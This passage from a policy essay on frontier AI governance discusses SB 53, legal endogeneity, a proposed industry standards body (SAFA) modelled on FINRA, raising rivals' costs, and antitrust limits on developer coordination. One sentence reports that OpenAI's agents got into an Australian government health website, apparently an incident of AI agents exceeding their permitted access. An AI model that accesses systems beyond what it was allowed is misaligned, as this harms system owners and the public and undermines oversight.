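Legislators can reduce vagueness in companies' frameworks by setting minimum contents. If every framework had to name its tests and say how often the company would run them, a framework that was vague on those points would violate the law. SB 53 lists ten subjects that a framework must address but lets the company decide how to address them. It does make it easier to see when a company weakens its commitments, because the company must publish a justification for any material change. But the company has 30 days to publish, so the public could spend a month reading a framework the company no longer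 follows.

### How a firm's own procedures become the law

The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied a slower way for companies to influence the law. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but didn't spell out how employers should comply. Employers responded with written policies, equal-opportunity offices and internal complaint procedures. Personnel managers and lawyers recommended these measures to one another until they looked like the obvious way to obey the law.

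Judges then began to accept these procedures. In Edelman's account, courts first mention a procedure in passing, then treat it as relevant to whether the employer discriminated, and finally defer to it without asking whether it works. She called this process legal endogeneity, because the organisations a law regulates help determine what the law means. In *When Organizations Rule* (2011), Edelman and colleagues examined more than 1,000 federal discrimination rulings from 1965 to 1999 and found that deference had grown over time. Judges were most likely to defer when plaintiffs had little power and when the ruling concerned conditions inside an organisation that judges could not observe directly.

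The Supreme Court gave complaint procedures a formal role in 1998. It held that an employer can defend itself against some harassment claims by showing that it took reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment, and that the employee unreasonably failed to use the procedures available. An employer deserves some credit for a good complaints office, but an employee who avoids an office because it never acts on complaints may lose the case as a result.

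Frontier AI seems well suited to the same process. The accord calls for controls that should ensure safety but does not define how safe a model must be. Judges can confirm that a company has a monitoring system, an internal team, an auditor and a board committee more easily than they can tell whether the system would catch a dangerous model. Evaluators and lawyers who move between companies will recommend similar arrangements. In ten years, a developer might defend itself after an accident by showing that it had all four layers of the accord, and a court might never ask whether any of them had delayed a release. Responsible Care's certificates had no measurable effect on emissions or accidents, which suggests that such paperwork can be poor evidence of safety.

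The process is not inevitable. California's complaint focuses on what OpenAI did rather than on its policies, and the *T.J. Hooper* ruling allows a court to find the standard practice inadequate. Plaintiffs in AI accident cases may also have advantages over those in employment cases, because a state attorney general has far more resources than a single dismissed worker, and a large hacking incident leaves records that outside experts can examine. Edelman's research is a reason for courts to ask for those records before crediting a company for its procedures.

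### Protecting careful firms

The case for codifying a voluntary practice is that careful developers no longer lose customers to careless ones if the law requires both to take the same precautions. A developer that adopts a practice early therefore has a reason to campaign for a law that mandates it.

How well the law protects a careful firm depends on the penalty. In the earlier example of five firms with a shared reputation, a firm that skipped a safeguard while the other four adopted it came out 6 units ahead. A law removes that advantage if the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught exceeds 6 units. If regulators catch three offenders in ten, the fine must exceed 20 units.

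A $1 million fine under SB 53 is probably enough to make a large developer publish a framework or a system card, which cost little. It is unlikely to make the same company delay a major model for a month, which could cost far more in lost sales. SB 53 therefore mainly prevents rivals from undercutting a careful firm by skipping inexpensive practices, which would have saved them little anyway. The daily penalties in the June federal draft, or a European fine of 3% of turnover, could protect more expensive safeguards. For a developer with $20 billion in turnover, the European maximum would be $600 million, which is enough to change a release decision if the company believes the Commission would impose it.

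## Who gains when the leading companies write the standard?

A law can stop careless companies from undercutting careful ones, but someone has to decide what counts as careless. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body that would test the most capable AI models before release. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have since planned to set up a version of it themselves, without a government regulator above it. These three competitors would then have a large say in which models need testing, how strict the tests are and who is qualified to run them.

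### Hassabis's proposal

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis took the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) as his model. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) explains that FINRA is a private nonprofit that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers, licenses them and watches the markets for manipulation. Its members' fees fund it, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises it.

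The AI body would choose the benchmarks used to decide which models count as "frontier". Developers would share those models with it for testing up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before deployment in the United States, whether it was foreign or domestic and whether or not its weights were public. The body would update its tests perhaps every quarter and eventually write secret ones, so that developers couldn't tune their models to pass. It could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the dangers became serious enough.

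Hassabis expected industry to provide most of the money for the AI watchdog he proposed, because the watchdog would need expensive experts and a lot of computing power. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), independent experts would hold a majority on the board, and he hoped to have the watchdog running before the end of the year.

Many of his competitors liked the idea. Kahn (2026) reports in *A FINRA for AI?* that Satya Nadella of Microsoft endorsed it and that Altman and Elon Musk called it thoughtful. Even David Sacks, a former White House adviser who had generally opposed regulating technology companies, preferred it to direct government control.

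Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares Hassabis's plan with those of Amodei and Altman. Amodei wanted a federal agency that could block a model's release, as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an aircraft. Altman preferred a US-led international forum that would certify countries as well as companies. All three wanted outsiders to test frontier models before release, but only Amodei wanted the government to have the final say from the start.

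### From a public body to a private one

Treasury secretary Scott Bessent considered an AI regulator that would report to the SEC, according to Scripps News, and the White House drafted an executive order. The order stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia objected publicly, according to *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government became more involved.

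By 24 September the three companies were going ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch their joint body by the end of the year or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026). They had tentatively named it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). OpenAI had already confirmed that they were working together, but the details of the plan come from unnamed sources.

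SAFA would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, explain how companies should keep their earlier voluntary promises, and certify auditors. Most of this work is badly needed. For instance, companies that signed the White House accord have to hire auditors before anyone has agreed on what qualifies an auditor. The working group had not decided whether SAFA would test models itself. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some testing, but some members of the group thought it lacked the resources to do enough.

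The group was also discussing who might run SAFA. Possible leaders included Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, who led the White House science office under President Biden. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, the head of METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. The group had not yet contacted some of these people. Barnes would be well qualified, but she could have a conflict of interest because METR might one day need SAFA's certificate.

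By early December 2026 there was no public sign that SAFA had launched. Hassabis had stepped down from running Google's AI work in August, but stayed on as DeepMind's chair and planned to spend more time on policy, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). On 4 December he supported AI principles that King Charles launched at Buckingham Palace, but these were not designed as a basis for regulation.

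### What FINRA can do that SAFA could not

FINRA's authority comes from Congress, which in 1938 allowed associations of brokers to regulate their members under the SEC's supervision. Most firms that trade securities for the public must now belong to FINRA.

| | FINRA | A private AI body with no regulator above it |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | The law requires it for most brokers | Companies join if they wish and can leave |
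| New rules | The SEC reviews them and can change existing ones | The body's board or members decide |
| Punishment | Fines, suspension, or a ban from the business | Fines that members accept by contract, expulsion, bad publicity |
| Appeals | To the SEC, then to a federal court | Whatever procedure the founders create |
| Failure to enforce | The SEC can discipline FINRA | Members, customers and journalists can complain |

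A developer that failed SAFA's tests could therefore release its model anyway. Its customers might object, but xAI did not lose a defence contract over its missing model card. The founders could sign a contract agreeing to pay fines for breaking the rules, but a company facing a large enough fine could leave SAFA.

SAFA would also depend heavily on a few members. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so it can discipline one without endangering its own budget. If three companies supplied most of SAFA's money, any of them could cripple it by leaving.

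A government regulator would help with these problems but would not necessarily be strict. Kahn describes complaints that FINRA itself is too lenient. Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of favouring the brokerages that fund it, and one of its former enforcement chiefs thinks some large firms find its fines cheaper than compliance. In the first year that FINRA could label high-risk firms as "restricted", it labelled none, although a consulting firm that advises securities litigators found at least 13 in public records that seemed to deserve the label.

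Copying FINRA's legal position would also be awkward. The SEC is the only federal agency with explicit authority from Congress to delegate powers to an industry self-regulator, and it has no particular expertise in biological weapons or hacking. Giving that authority to a better-suited agency would probably require a new law.

### Raising rivals' costs

The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) how a company can profit from a rule that raises its own costs. Suppose a testing rule adds $1 per customer to a large developer's costs and $4 per customer to each small rival's. If the rivals' higher costs push the market price up by $3, the large developer makes $2 more per customer. Salop and Scheffman pointed out that this can be easier than driving rivals out by selling at a loss, because the large company doesn't have to lose money first.

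In an early example from coal mining, which reached the US Supreme Court in 1965, a small mine operator alleged that large operators had agreed with the miners' union to impose high wages across the industry. The large mines used more machines and fewer miners per ton, so higher wages hurt them less. The court held that such an agreement would not be exempt from antitrust law merely because it concerned wages.

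Part of the cost of AI testing is fixed, so testing is harder on small companies. A $20 million evaluation would be 0.1% of annual revenue for a developer that takes in $20 billion and 10% for one that takes in $200 million. Axios notes that the three leading developers already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts that a complicated certification process would require.

In September, Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails, but wrote that the dispute was over "who writes them, who gets to participate" and whose interests they protect (quoted in CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*).

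Cohere might not have to take SAFA's tests, since Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier. But its customers could start asking for a SAFA certificate anyway, because purchasing departments like simple requirements. Gomez also has an interest in keeping standards undemanding, since Cohere's safety framework scored lowest of the twelve that Stelling and colleagues compared, but that doesn't mean he is wrong about the danger.

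Even with the exemption, a growing startup would face the full cost just as its models became good enough to threaten the founders. Rules can also exclude a competitor even if they cost little to follow. If SAFA required every developer to be able to withdraw a dangerous model, a company that publishes its weights could never comply, because it can't recall the copies people have downloaded. That rule might be sensible for models that help people build weapons, but applying it to models that merely compete with the founders' products would be an excuse to ban a rival's business model.

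### Choosing a standard that members already meet

The founding companies could also make the opposite mistake and write rules that require nothing of them. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* accepts that the leading developers have much of the technical expertise, but argues that companies that might benefit from weak oversight cannot write the rules that bind them. When chemical manufacturers wrote their own rules, pollution from member companies fell no faster than pollution from non-members.

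In the 1950s, American carmakers agreed to share their research and patents on reducing exhaust fumes. In 1969 the Justice Department accused them of using the arrangement to delay pollution controls, partly by agreeing that none would install a device before the others. The companies settled without admitting this. If the accusation was right, the arrangement removed the main reason for any of them to move first, which was the fear that a rival would advertise a cleaner car.

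SAFA could have a similar effect on disclosure or outside evaluation. If it adopted OpenAI's terms for evaluators as the industry standard, OpenAI could point to its certificate when critics said they preferred Anthropic's broader terms. A minimum standard therefore needs to allow members to exceed it, and preferably encourage them to.

### Would it weaken the case for law?

Senator Bernie Sanders said in September that the world needs "binding international safety rules, not voluntary standards from the industry". Voluntary measures can forestall legislation by making it seem less necessary, as Maxwell and colleagues showed for pollution, and there are signs that SAFA could have this effect. The White House wanted the companies to agree before it did more. House Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN that Congress was "obviously less qualified" than the developers to understand the technology, and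 wanted them to work out standards alongside the government.

On 10 November, Australia announced plans for compulsory safety rules, a new regulator and significant penalties, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). Developers would have to allow independent evaluation and report incidents rapidly. The government left the thresholds and start date to be decided later. It announced the plans alongside the findings of a review of how OpenAI's agents got into an Australian government health website, so that accident seems to have influenced Australia more than the industry's work on standards did.

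Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, told Kahn's readers that he understood the practical case for starting with a voluntary system but wanted a clear plan for making it mandatory. Hassabis's proposal at least outlined one. The companies lost the mandatory stage when they gave up on government involvement, because a private SAFA can't make its tests a condition of selling in the US. Congress could still add that requirement later.

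### Who chooses the evaluators

Developers currently choose their own evaluators, who may have other business with them, as Accenture does with Anthropic. SAFA's certificates could show that an evaluator is competent, but that evaluator can still worry about losing a client.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested a way to make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. Factories there had to hire and pay auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues reported in 2013 on a two-year trial that instead assigned auditors to some factories at random. A central fund paid these auditors a fixed fee, and other technicians repeated some of their measurements. The randomly assigned auditors were 80% less likely than ordinary auditors to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit. Their factories also cut their pollution, presumably because they could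 no longer count on a friendly report.

SAFA could collect a levy from developers and assign evaluators in much the same way. Random assignment would be harder than in Gujarat, since few groups can test a frontier model for biological risks and it takes weeks to learn how a developer works. But SAFA could choose from a short list of qualified evaluators and stop developers from dismissing one after an unfavourable report. Certification alone, which the companies reportedly planned in September, would let developers choose their own evaluators.

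### Why Meta and Nvidia objected

Critics such as Gomez and Sanders worry that the large companies want too much control or too little law. Meta and Nvidia opposed the body for other reasons. Zuckerberg advised President Trump against it in a phone call over the summer, according to a Politico report that Scripps News cites. Huang, whose company makes most of the chips used in AI, called the warnings about AI alarming and irresponsible. In The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), he rejected as unscientific the idea that AI could destroy humanity.

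Nvidia and Meta both have commercial reasons to object. Nvidia would probably sell fewer chips if developers slowed down, and Meta would have to meet standards that three competitors had written. The working group did not expect to include Meta in the first round of evaluations, but Meta's models would be covered if they crossed SAFA's threshold. Both companies nevertheless signed the White House accord two weeks after Huang's remarks. They may have preferred terms that their competitors hadn't written, or terms vague enough to require little of them.

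### What can be said for the companies

The companies' best argument is that they know the most about their own models. In July the head of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation resigned after about three months, and Kahn writes that the center seemed to have lost influence in disputes within the administration. A government that struggles to keep its experts will need help from industry to write a useful test. But a standards body can require developers to explain how their models work without giving them a vote on the passing score. People without a stake in the result can then decide how much risk is acceptable.

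Industry can also revise its rules faster than a legislature can. Hassabis's quarterly updates would suit tests that become obsolete within months, while California would have to pass another law to change the list of incidents in SB 53. But speed also makes rules easier to weaken. Anthropic rewrote its framework quickly when its pledge to pause became inconvenient. SAFA could reduce this risk by letting its staff tighten a test immediately but requiring public notice and an independent vote before anyone loosens one.

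The third argument is the most direct answer to Gomez, because duties that apply only to the largest developers can't bankrupt small ones. SB 53 limits duties this way with a revenue threshold. Hassabis would base the threshold on a model's abilities instead, which makes sense if a small company can build a dangerous model. Charging fees in proportion to revenue would let SAFA test such a model without making the small company pay as much as Google.

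### The antitrust problem

American companies can legally copy each other's safety practices. Agreeing to adopt them is riskier, because the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain competition. A de facto standard that spreads by imitation therefore raises fewer legal problems than a standard that rivals negotiate in a standards body. A public promise to slow down if a competitor does the same falls between imitation and negotiation, because a court might treat the competitor's reply as acceptance of an offer.

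Four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in September, claiming that the companies had agreed to slow AI development. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements. Amodei had written that coordinating on the pace of development would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman had said OpenAI would not wait for one. Similar statements don't by themselves prove an agreement, so the consumers may well lose, but the case shows that plaintiffs can cite a company's public enthusiasm for cooperation in a complaint.

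Good intentions are not a complete defence under antitrust law. In the 1970s an engineers' society banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering led to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978 because antitrust law is based on the premise that competition is good, and an industry cannot decide privately that competition is too dangerous. AI developers that agreed to slow down because racing was unsafe would be making a similar argument.

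Courts treat standard-setting more leniently than other agreements between competitors, provided that the competitors don't rig it. In 1980 steel companies packed a meeting of a private fire-safety association with about 230 recruits, who helped defeat, by four votes, a proposal to approve plastic pipes for electrical wiring. In 1988 the Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the largest American maker of steel conduit, which the plastic pipes would have competed with. The Court recognised that private safety standards can benefit consumers, but only if the process prevents members with an economic interest from biasing it.

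*Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, a 2025 paper on cooperation between developers, describes real concern inside the companies that working together could attract antitrust scrutiny, and notes that Anthropic has asked regulators to explain what is allowed. SAFA could reduce its exposure in several ways:

- It could agree on how to test a model and report the results, while each company decides alone when to release it, what to charge and how fast to train the next one.
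- Its staff could collect confidential test results without passing them to competitors' product teams.
- It could let outsiders participate, balance the votes among different interests, explain its decisions and hear appeals. A 2004 law reduces the damages that standards bodies with such procedures may have to pay, but does not extend that protection to the companies taking part.
- It could ask the Justice Department to review its plans. A favourable answer would not stop private lawsuits or bind the states, and California gains a new law against monopolisation in 2027, according to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026).

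Pace is the hardest subject to handle this way, because an agreement to slow down directly limits what companies produce. Legislation is the safest route, since companies can lobby together for a law and then obey it without breaking antitrust rules. In November, Amodei asked for a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model could help build its successor, as Gupta reports in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*. If Congress imposed that delay, developers would not have to negotiate it with one another.

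### Telling a protective standard from a self-serving one

To judge whether a standard is self-serving, it is more useful to ask whether its founders also have to change than whether rivals face high costs, because a careless developer ought to find it expensive to comply. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all passed SAFA's first assessment without altering anything, the standard would have made none of them safer, whatever it did to their competitors. If one of them had to delay a release or fix a monitoring system, outsiders would have some evidence that the standard was more than a barrier to entry. The founders could stage a small failure for appearances, so outsiders would need to examine the details.

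A small developer's experience would reveal a lot about whether SAFA resembles Gomez's cartel. SAFA could publish its tests for free, as J.P. Morgan did with RiskMetrics, and withhold only the questions that must stay secret to prevent cheating. It could accept a cheaper safeguard that protected as well as the founders' own. It would look much more like a cartel if it charged every company the same large fee, kept its criteria private or insisted on methods that only the founders used.

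The board's membership would be informative, but an independent majority means little if the founders can appoint and remove its members, or if those members hope to work for the founders later. The board's votes would be better evidence. If it never decides against a company that pays for it, either the companies are unusually careful or the board isn't supervising them much.

The wording of the founders' proposals can also reveal their priorities. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the plan OpenAI published in June specified how federal law should override state law far more fully than how to measure dangerous abilities or choose assessors. Anthropic has since taken a different view of state law. In November, Amodei wanted federal rules to set a minimum and urged states to adopt stricter ones where necessary. A company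 using SAFA to avoid regulation would have little reason to do this.
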